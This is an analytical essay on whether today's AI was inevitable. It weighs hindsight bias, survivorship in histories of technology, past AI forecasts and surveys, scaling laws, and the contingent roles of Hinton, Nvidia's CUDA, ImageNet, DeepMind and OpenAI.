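His clearest example comes from the bond market. In December 2003, after American forces captured Saddam Hussein, the price of US Treasury bonds rose, and Bloomberg News attributed the rise to doubts that the capture would curb terrorism. Half an hour later the price had fallen, and a new headline attributed the fall to the capture too, because it made riskier investments more attractive. If an explanation would have fit the opposite result equally well, it is no reason to think the actual result was likely. This also applies to AI, where cheap computing, abundant data and eager investors make a satisfying account of why neural networks succeeded. If neural networks had stalled, a historian could have written an equally satisfying account of huge bills, unreliable programs and investors who lost patience, supported throughout by real facts.

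Taleb overstates his case when he writes that almost no technologies of note came from design and planning. The Manhattan Project planned and built the atomic bomb. He also says that whether an event is a Black Swan, his term for a rare and momentous surprise, depends on the observer, since the September 11 attacks surprised the victims but not the attackers. AI may likewise have surprised the public while a few researchers expected it, but only what those researchers wrote at the time can settle that.

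### Twenty technologies, six histories

Even a reader with no hindsight bias at all would face another problem, which is that people mostly write histories of technologies that succeeded.

Suppose engineers are working on twenty possible technologies. To succeed, each one needs a laboratory to get it working, an investor to pay for it, and some vital component to become cheap. If each of these steps has an independent two-in-three chance, a technology passes all three about 30 percent of the time. On average, about six of the twenty will succeed, and the number will fall between four and eight nearly four times in five.

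Historians then write books about the six technologies that succeeded. In every book the laboratory succeeds, the investor pays and the component becomes cheap, so all eighteen steps succeed. This is because the historians chose only technologies that had passed all three steps. Even if the books are accurate and leave out nothing about the six, anyone who reads only them will conclude that such steps hardly ever fail.

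A complete record of all twenty would show, on average, about 13 getting past the laboratory, 9 finding an investor and 6 getting their cheap component. That makes about 42 attempted steps, of which 28 succeeded. This is the expected success rate of two in three, but the failures are all in the fourteen missing histories.

The chance that those particular six would all succeed was less than one in a thousand, and so was the chance that all twenty would fail. A historian could therefore truthfully say that the period was bound to produce some new technology, and a reader could easily conclude that it was bound to produce these six.

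If each technology had instead had a 95 percent chance, about nineteen of the twenty would have succeeded, and their histories would have run just as smoothly. So a reader can't tell from a smooth history whether the chance was 30 percent or 95 percent. A reader could estimate the chance by comparing the number of successes and failures, but only if someone had kept a list of the failures.

A trend line chosen after the fact hides the same kind of selection. If 100 measures of technical progress, such as prices, speeds and error rates, each had an even chance of improving or stalling in any two-year period, about three would improve in all five periods of a decade by luck alone. Someone looking for a trend to explain the decade would find and plot those three, and their progress would look like a law of nature. Yet each would still have only an even chance of improving in the next period.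 An unbroken run would be impressive if the measure had been picked at the start, because luck would produce one only about 3 percent of the time.

Some trends in AI surely reflect real regularities. A trend is better evidence of one if somebody chose the measure, the starting year and the scale before the results came in. A scaling law that researchers stated before they trained the larger models is therefore much stronger evidence than a line drawn in hindsight from the transistor to the chatbot.

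### What would be better evidence

None of this shows that AI was contingent. Hindsight bias makes a feeling of inevitability weak evidence, because people would feel much the same about many outcomes that had been far from certain. The feeling can still be correct, as it is about this morning's sunrise, so its weakness as evidence does not count against inevitability.

The experiments don't justify a large correction. If knowing an outcome typically doubles its apparent odds, as in Fischhoff's data, someone who now feels that AI had been 90 percent likely should lower that estimate to about 82 percent. This adjustment is crude because reading a short passage about Nepal, as Fischhoff's subjects did, is not much like living through ten years of AI news. But someone who is firmly convinced that AI was coming, and has good reasons, shouldn't drop to 50 percent because of hindsight bias alone.

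People can learn from outcomes. Fischhoff imagined a judge who had seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, and then learned that they had won another. The judge could reasonably raise the estimate of their chances above 50 percent. Blank and colleagues report that some scholars regard hindsight bias as a natural by-product of this kind of learning. If someone thought AI's chance of arriving was either 30 or 95 percent, and considered both equally likely, then seeing it arrive should raise their confidence in the higher figure from 50 to about 76 percent. The mistake is to raise it again because the story of AI's arrival is convincing, which counts the same evidence twice.

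Roese and Vohs add that people can safely use what they learn in hindsight to plan, but that it misleads them when they judge what others could have known. The discovery that large neural networks work so well is a good reason to expect more from them, but it doesn't show that investors in 2010 should have predicted this success or were bound to fund the research.

Critics of inevitability also need to be careful, because a story in which everything depended on one event can be as neat as a story of destiny. Someone who says "If that investor had said no, there would be no AI" has picked the decisive moment afterwards. Roese and Vohs note that imagining a different outcome usually weakens hindsight bias, but can strengthen it when the imagined change supplies a satisfying cause. For example, if a tennis player would have won by training harder, her defeat starts to look like the predictable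 result of not training harder.

A single outcome can't show how likely it was beforehand. As Fischhoff pointed out, nobody can refute a person who says that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7 percent, or 98.6 percent. The absence of war disproved only an estimate of 100 percent, and the arrival of AI disproved only an estimate of zero. Better evidence about whether AI was inevitable has to come from something other than the outcome.

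Forecasts recorded in advance are one source of evidence, because hindsight can't alter them. They are useful even if forecasters remember their predictions accurately. Psychologists may have been too quick to assume that scientists don't. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes Blank and colleagues, who wrote in 2026 that researchers had taken hindsight bias about their own predictions for granted. But the record has to include the forecasts that failed. If enough people guess, someone will name the right decade, and picking out that person afterwards repeats the error of the six histories.

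Independent rediscovery is another kind of evidence. If several teams reached the same invention separately, removing one of them would probably not have prevented it. Comparison with technologies that stalled would supply the fourteen missing histories. A fair comparison requires choosing technologies by how promising they looked at the time, including to the people paying for them, before looking up what became of each.

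## Was today's AI predicted before it arrived?

The forecasters Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg wrote more than a decade in advance that they expected machines to match people around the 2020s. All three reasoned mainly from the falling price of computing, which makes their forecasts specific enough to check.

### Forecasts from the price of computing

The most detailed argument is in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec, a roboticist, started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. He then extended the trend in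 how much computing power $1,000 could buy and concluded that home computers would reach that speed before 2030.

The hardware forecast did well. In 2025 a top gaming graphics card cost about $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, and performed about 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second. (The comparison is a bit generous, since a graphics card is more specialized than the all-purpose computers Moravec had in mind.)

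Moravec was less accurate about the economics. He thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person, so AI research would have to wait for cheap computing. Instead, companies paid for very large amounts of computing. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take one of Moravec's home computers more than 6,000 years. He did foresee that manufacturers would train software on big central machines and then copy it. But he suggested machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, and even one of those would have needed about six years to train GPT-4.

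Moravec also compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving in the foothills, and physical dexterity and social interaction on the peaks. Machines did become good at proving theorems before they became dexterous. But fluent conversation, which presumably belongs with social interaction, came before serious mathematics, the reverse of the order his map implied.

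Kurzweil, an inventor, predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's speed around 2019. He also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person in typed conversation. Language models have since passed versions of that test, so this date looks about right, or even slightly late. The hardware date was too early because his estimate of the brain's speed was about 200 times Moravec's. He also expected people to dictate most of their text to computers by 2009.

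If computing per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, a disagreement by a factor of 200 moves the forecast date by less than eight years. This makes such forecasts robust, but it also means that a forecaster can get the decade right without understanding much about brains.

Legg predicted human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range from 2018 to 2036, according to Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009). He reasoned partly that computers performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would be commonplace by 2020, but no publicly ranked supercomputer reached that speed until 2022. At the end of 2011 he kept his forecast and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato could chat, caption images and stack blocks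 with a robot arm, but it came in 2022, more than two years late, and lacked hearing.

Legg still largely stands by the date, though he now distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he sees even odds of an agent by 2028 that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, with full AGI three to six years after that. His record is impressive, but he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and spent the following years trying to make his forecast come true.

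### The forecasts that failed

These three are famous partly because later events bore them out. Other predictions were wrong by decades, even though they came from founders of the field who knew more about AI than almost anyone alive. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

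Other specialists erred in the opposite direction. Moravec reported in 1998 that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and suggested a few centuries instead. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1973 survey in which most respondents thought that something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away, which isn't obviously wrong.

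With guesses this scattered, somebody was likely to be right. If 20 people each picked a year at random from a given century, there would be about an 88 percent chance that at least one would land within five years of the true date. So a good forecast is weak evidence that the date was predictable. It would be stronger evidence if people could have identified the good forecasters beforehand.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a database of AI predictions to compare experts with other people, and reported that their predictions looked much alike. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* traced that finding to a spreadsheet mistake. The column Armstrong and Sotala had read as marking experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. They agreed that this was a mistake, so their finding isn't evidence either way about whether experts predict better.

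Moravec had a reason for trusting his own forecast over Simon's. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, he wrote, but AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second throughout, because budgets shrank and more researchers shared them. He offered this explanation after the failures, and explanations that excuse past errors deserve suspicion. But he also pointed to computer chess, which kept its access to the biggest machines because sponsors enjoyed the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily until they reached world-champion level, which is decent evidence that the rest of the field was held back by a lack of computing power.

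### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid the problem of selecting only the predictions that came true, because they record everyone who answers. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and Katja Grace has led a series since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes her first, which went to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and drew 352 replies, a response rate of 21 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which asked 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace's two earlier surveys defined this milestone the same way, while Müller and Bostrom and a separate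 survey from 2019 used somewhat different definitions.

| Asked in | Who answered | Even chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's experts | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Grace's first survey | 2061 |
| 2019 | A separate survey of AI researchers | 2060 |
| 2022 | Grace's second survey | 2060 |
| 2023 | Grace's third survey | 2047 |

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers moved their forecast date one year earlier. Within a year of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, they had moved it another thirteen years earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the 2019 survey, found that a small panel of earlier respondents had moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076. That change was not statistically significant, but it does not suggest that researchers expected the progress of the next few years.

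The dates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023 some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put the date 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, which is nearly the same question, the date went from 2047 to 2116. Rewording a question could therefore shift the forecast more than seven years of AI progress had. Forecasts for concrete tasks were steadier. For the 32 tasks included in both of the last two surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average.

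The 2023 respondents expected it to be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, but OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven in under three years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported in September that the result shows the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". Hobbyist forecasters were closer but still expected it too late. In June 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, although only 17 people had answered and the question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

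### Benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on several AI tests in each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. Forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and about 52 percent by 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, they expected 57.1 percent, and the best model scored 67.5 percent. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent confidence ranges.

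The forecasters had some excuses. The prize money came to about $20 per person per question. The record on MATH appeared on the day the forecasts fell due, and if it had come a day later, they would have looked much better. But they overestimated progress on a test of how well vision models resist deliberately misleading images, so they weren't simply pessimistic about AI.

A year later, some forecasters did well. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the predictions for June 2023, including his own. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. Forecasters on Metaculus did slightly better, while those on Hypermind again missed badly on MMLU. So a well-informed person who had learned from the surprising results of 2022 could predict scores a year ahead fairly accurately.

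Forecasting three years ahead was harder. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier tournaments. It asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For the results AI achieved on three other tests, MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, specialists had given chances of between 21 and 44 percent and superforecasters between 7 and 20 percent. The specialists were clearly more accurate, though they too had thought the Olympiad result unlikely.

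The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times too high. Their underestimates of AI therefore don't reflect a general habit of underrating new technology.

Forecasters have since made better short-range predictions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey for 2025 predicted test scores about right but underestimated AI companies' revenue. This accuracy doesn't settle the long-range dispute, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

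### Forecasters who changed their minds in 2026

People who follow AI closely have also had trouble predicting its timing. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. By the end of 2025 the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and put his own forecast at around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

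In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4 percent. They now all think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless progress is deliberately slowed.

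If METR is right, AI's contribution was running about five months ahead of the original scenario, so the group's revision in late 2025 made its forecast less accurate, at least on this measure. That error is more telling than the new date, which nobody can check yet. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of the 2027 milestone at somewhat under 50 percent and complained that people should have made a large part of this change months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

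Other experts were far more cautious in a survey from April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in that case expected it in 2050. The definition was demanding, since the system had to beat 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at reasonable cost. But different definitions alone can hardly explain a gap of more than twenty years, and informed people also disagree about when AGI will arrive.

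### What scaling laws made predictable

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known scaling laws for language models. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each next fragment of text), and its loss is its average error at this. If the model gave the correct word a probability *p*, the loss on that word is −ln *p*, so confident wrong guesses cost a lot. Kaplan's team found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power, data and model size. For computing power *C*, used efficiently, the curve was roughly

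loss = constant × *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, so it typically gives the correct word a probability of about 13.5 percent. With ten times the computing power, that rises to about 17 percent. The curve held over many factors of ten, so these small gains added up, and the data showed no sign that the trend was about to end.

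This was real foresight. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that models built to the 2020 recipe were too big and trained on too little text, but this correction made scaling look more promising.

The loss curve doesn't show when a model will be able to do what people want from it, such as write a program or prove a theorem. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes the task about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability to do the task. A forecaster who measured the steps could predict it, and OpenAI did predict GPT-4's success on some programming problems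 this way. But the forecaster has to know in advance which steps matter and how they relate to the loss.

Researchers also find improvements that the curve leaves out. The jump on MATH in 2022 came from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on mathematical text and prompted to reason step by step. Steinhardt attributed part of the following year's gain of about 18 points to training a model to write its solutions in separate steps, which its developers had done only to make the solutions easier to read. On MMLU, by contrast, he thought most of the gain came from scale.

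A scaling law doesn't include dates either. Suppose the price of computing halves every two and a half years and a laboratory wants 1,000 times as much of it. On a fixed budget, the laboratory will wait 25 years. If it can multiply its budget by 100, it will wait about eight. The scaling law is the same in both cases, and the 17-year difference comes entirely from the larger budget. Moravec assumed that nobody would spend much, and forecasters for 2025 still underestimated the revenue that helps fund this spending.

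### Foreseeable to whom, and how precisely?

By the late 1990s, anyone who took the trend in computing seriously could have foreseen cheap brain-scale hardware around the 2020s. Predicting that the software would follow soon after was more speculative, and most specialists did not expect it. Many of them were still unsure about neural networks when one won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. From 2020, researchers with access to scaling results could closely predict the loss of a much larger model. They could sometimes predict its abilities too, but mostly only a year or so ahead.

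Insiders had an advantage over everyone else, and the public had the least warning. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's results that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. So when an executive at a leading company says that progress has been predictable, that may be true given what the executive could see, but a legislator or voter could still have been right to be surprised.

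In nearly all the recent forecasting errors about mathematics and language, AI arrived earlier than people expected. These errors are a strong reason to doubt anyone who claims to know the timing, but not to doubt eventual arrival. If anything, they support it, since an ability that arrived 24 years early was evidently within reach. Similarly, geologists can be sure that an active fault will produce an earthquake without knowing the year.

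Being predictable doesn't make an event inevitable either. Wedding guests can accurately predict the date from their invitation, although the couple could still call the wedding off. Most of these forecasts estimate how soon AI will arrive if people keep building it, and they leave open whether people could stop. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown.

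## How much did AI's path depend on particular people, decisions and money?

Forecasters who extended trends in computing assumed that somebody would keep paying for the research. At several points between 1987 and 2022, the people who did were a small group acting against the advice of most people around them. These episodes can support a strong case that AI was contingent. Documents and memoirs record who made each decision, who objected and roughly what it cost. How long AI would have taken without the decision is conjecture, and histories seldom include an estimate. Even a rough estimate is more useful than the claim that AI would never have been built without a particular person, because a delay of six months matters much less than a delay of ten years.

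### The 2012 AlexNet result

From 2010, research teams competed each year to write a program that could identify what was in a photograph. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, won with AlexNet, a neural network they had built under Geoffrey Hinton's supervision. With five guesses per picture, it was right 85 percent of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards.

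A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a program shows it examples and nudges each parameter in the direction that makes the answers less wrong. In 1986, Hinton and two colleagues popularized backpropagation, an efficient way to work out those directions, and by the mid-1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to read checks. AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's, but it had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998.

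A network that size needs many examples, because it can memorize a few thousand pictures and still fail on a new one. The contest supplied 1.4 million labelled pictures from ImageNet, a collection started by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The network also needs a lot of arithmetic. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two Nvidia graphics cards in Krizhevsky's bedroom. According to Understanding AI, the cards were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. On a processor 200 times slower, one training run would have taken about three years, and Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining his network.

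The years just before 2012 are a rough test of what happens when one input is missing. In 2010 and 2011 the winners of the ImageNet contest used methods other than neural networks, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result. In 2011 a Swiss laboratory that had both neural networks and graphics chips won four contests, but with smaller collections of pictures, and Hsu writes that this did not change the field. So three unpopular projects, neural networks, graphics chips and ImageNet, had to be ready at the same time, although nobody had planned this.

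### Hinton and his funders

Neural networks were out of favor when Hinton began his career in the 1970s, and again after a revival in the late 1980s. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, describes sometimes fierce criticism from colleagues, especially Marvin Minsky of MIT. But he also quotes Hinton's admission that other methods worked a little better, so the skeptics had evidence for their view. Hinton thought for years that he lacked the right algorithm, and only later concluded that the main problem had been the small size of his networks.

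Canadian public money helped keep the work going. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) made Hinton a fellow in 1987, and he has told CIFAR that the offer was part of why he moved to Canada. The national science research council also supported him, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund a research program that Hinton led for ten years, at a cost of about $10 million over the decade. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among its early members. Sandusky was writing for CIFAR's own website, and CIFAR has every reason to stress its part, but very few other organizations were backing this research.

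Any large company or research agency could have paid a million dollars a year, but it was hard to find one that wanted to. How long the work would have been delayed without these researchers is conjecture. If Hinton alone had given up, LeCun, Bengio or the Swiss group might have produced a comparable result one to three years later. If the whole circle had dispersed in 2004, the delay could easily have been five years or more, because training a new set of PhD students takes about five years.

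### Nvidia's investment in CUDA

A graphics chip draws a video-game scene by doing many small calculations at once, and training a neural network can be split into small calculations too. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its graphics chips for other work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wasn't thinking about neural networks, but hoped scientists would use the chips for jobs such as simulating the weather or looking for oil.

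Huang put CUDA on every gaming chip because programmers prefer to write for machines that many people own. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* (2026), he says this raised the chips' cost by 50 percent when the company's gross margin was 35 percent. On a chip that sold for $100, the cost would have risen from $65 to $97.50, leaving $2.50 for everything else. Gamers wouldn't pay extra for a feature they didn't use. By his recollection, Nvidia's market value fell from between $6 billion and $8 billion to about $1.5 billion, and CUDA took a decade to pay off.

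Understanding AI reports that downloads of Nvidia's CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, and that board members worried the low share price would attract corporate raiders. The financial crisis also hit Nvidia's shares in 2008, so CUDA can't explain the whole fall in their price. Hinton emailed Nvidia to say that he had just told a thousand researchers to buy its cards and to ask for a free one, but the company refused.

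How much the lack of CUDA would have delayed AI depends on who was doing the work. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites researchers who trained neural networks on graphics chips as early as 2004, although they had to express their calculations as graphics operations. In 2012 a team at Google trained a large network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A rich company could therefore have done without CUDA, but two students working in a bedroom probably couldn't have. A delay of one to four years seems a fair guess.

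Huang made another unpopular choice in 2013, when he backed a proposal to support deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, despite a bad reaction from Nvidia's software team. He made AI the company's top priority, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Stephen Witt's *The Thinking Machine*. The reviewer estimates that this decision was worth a trillion dollars to Nvidia. It probably had much less effect on AI's timing, because AlexNet had already succeeded and researchers were buying Nvidia's chips anyway.

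### ImageNet and the 19-year estimate

Li began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007 to collect pictures of almost everything that has a name. At the time, most researchers in her field were trying to improve their algorithms and used very little data. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far", and she failed to win the federal grants she applied for. She planned to pay students to check the pictures, but dropped that plan when she and her student Jia Deng worked out how long it would take.

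The calculation is in Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*. They assumed 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures in each, three people to check every picture, and a speed of two pictures per second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

Then Li learned about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for small payments. About 49,000 of them, in 167 countries, worked on ImageNet between 2007 and 2010. This cut the time to about two years, during which Li's laboratory nearly ran out of money.

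The 19-year estimate for making ImageNet reflects Li's budget more than the difficulty of the job. It is the time one person would need working without ever stopping, or about 167,000 hours. Thirty students working six hours a week would have needed more than 18 years, but a company willing to pay $10 an hour could have hired enough people to finish within a year or so, for about $1.7 million. People therefore overstate the website's effect when they suggest that it saved the world more than 16 years.

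AlexNet also needed only a small part of the collection. Li had cut the contest down to 1,000 categories because the full set was unwieldy. On her assumptions, including a pace of two pictures a second, checking the candidates for 1,000 categories would take about 4,200 hours, or two years' work for one full-time employee. Nobody could keep up that pace all day, so the real figure would be several times higher, but a determined laboratory could still have managed it without Mechanical Turk.

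Few people thought anyone should try to build a collection of labelled pictures as large as ImageNet. In 2010 the next-largest collection that Li and Deng list for comparison had 131,000 pictures, against ImageNet's 15 million. When Li presented ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave her a poster rather than a talk. Someone else would probably have collected a million labelled pictures within one to three years, since the web was filling up with photographs and companies wanted to search them. That is conjecture, though, and Li's colleagues had shown no interest in doing it.

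### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for a long time. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but researchers took about three decades to accept the approach widely.

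Hooker's explanation is mostly about how processors handle memory. An ordinary processor takes instructions one after another and fetches its data through a single channel. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications of big grids of numbers, which quickly use up that channel's capacity. Some engineers built specialized machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these suited rival methods based on logic, and there were too few customers to pay for the others. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million, far more than most researchers could raise. In what she calls a fluke, video games then created a mass market for chips that could do the right kind of arithmetic.

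AI's use of graphics chips was only partly luck. Graphics and neural networks suit the same chips because both rely on the same mathematics, and in the 1980s Hinton was already editing essays about the need for massively parallel computing. People who know what kind of machine they need will probably notice when one goes on sale. But nobody in AI controlled when that would happen. If gamers had been content with flat, simple pictures, cheap parallel chips might have come many years later.

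The lottery also affects which kind of AI people build. Early choices make some later options easier and others harder, which is called path dependence. After neural networks succeeded on graphics chips, companies designed new chips around them, which made other approaches relatively slow. Hooker describes capsule networks, a newer design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialized ones. Spiking networks, which imitate the on-off signals of real neurons and use much less energy, also never became widely used. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) attributes this in large part to the difficulty of running them on standard hardware.

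Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this narrowing in a large archive of AI papers. They found that the variety of topics had stopped growing in recent years, and that research involving companies was less varied and more influential than research at universities. These findings fit path dependence, but the same thing would also happen if deep learning were simply the best method and researchers had noticed. As Hooker acknowledges, it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her argument is strong evidence against the claim that AI had to arrive by the present technical route, but weaker evidence that AI might never have arrived, because the neglected idea survived.

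### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with no product in mind. A prominent AI researcher told Hassabis that his plan was "just nonsense", according to Blockworks, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. There Hassabis met Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who feared that such AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, according to millicosm in *Book Review*. Thiel was paying for the conference, according to LittleSis. Business Insider reports that Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, and got his attention at a party by talking about the strengths of bishops and knights in chess.

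In December 2010 Thiel's firm bought nearly half of DeepMind for $2.3 million, which valued the whole company at about $5 million. Founders with several willing backers don't usually give up half their company for so little, so the price suggests that another investor could not easily have replaced Thiel.

A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's book describes how DeepMind came to be sold. By late 2012 Thiel would not invest more because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked raising money and wanted a guaranteed supply of computing power. He rejected an offer from Elon Musk. He also rejected a higher one from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. In 2014 he sold DeepMind to Google. Musk may have helped to interest Google by boasting to Larry Page about his own stake in DeepMind.

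The many accidents in this story probably made little direct difference to when language models arrived. Google already had its own neural-network researchers and had bought Hinton's small company for $44 million. DeepMind put much of its effort into games and underestimated scaling laws around 2019. Without DeepMind, today's language models might have arrived a few months later, or possibly no later.

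DeepMind's indirect effect may have been larger, since Google's purchase of it alarmed Musk and Altman, who then founded OpenAI. A long series of accidents connects Thiel's introduction to Hassabis at a conference with ChatGPT, but such a series is poor evidence that the first accident was indispensable. Without the introduction, Thiel might have met Hassabis some other way, another investor might have funded DeepMind, Google might have alarmed Musk without DeepMind, or Altman might have started a laboratory without being alarmed. If each of these four alternatives had an independent 40 percent chance of happening, removing the introduction would have prevented OpenAI only about 13 percent of the time.

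### OpenAI's bet on scale

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. Musk had argued for that figure a month earlier, in an email that OpenAI later published. He thought a smaller number would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever the others didn't give. By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, in total about a seventh of the amount pledged. Musk left in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July.

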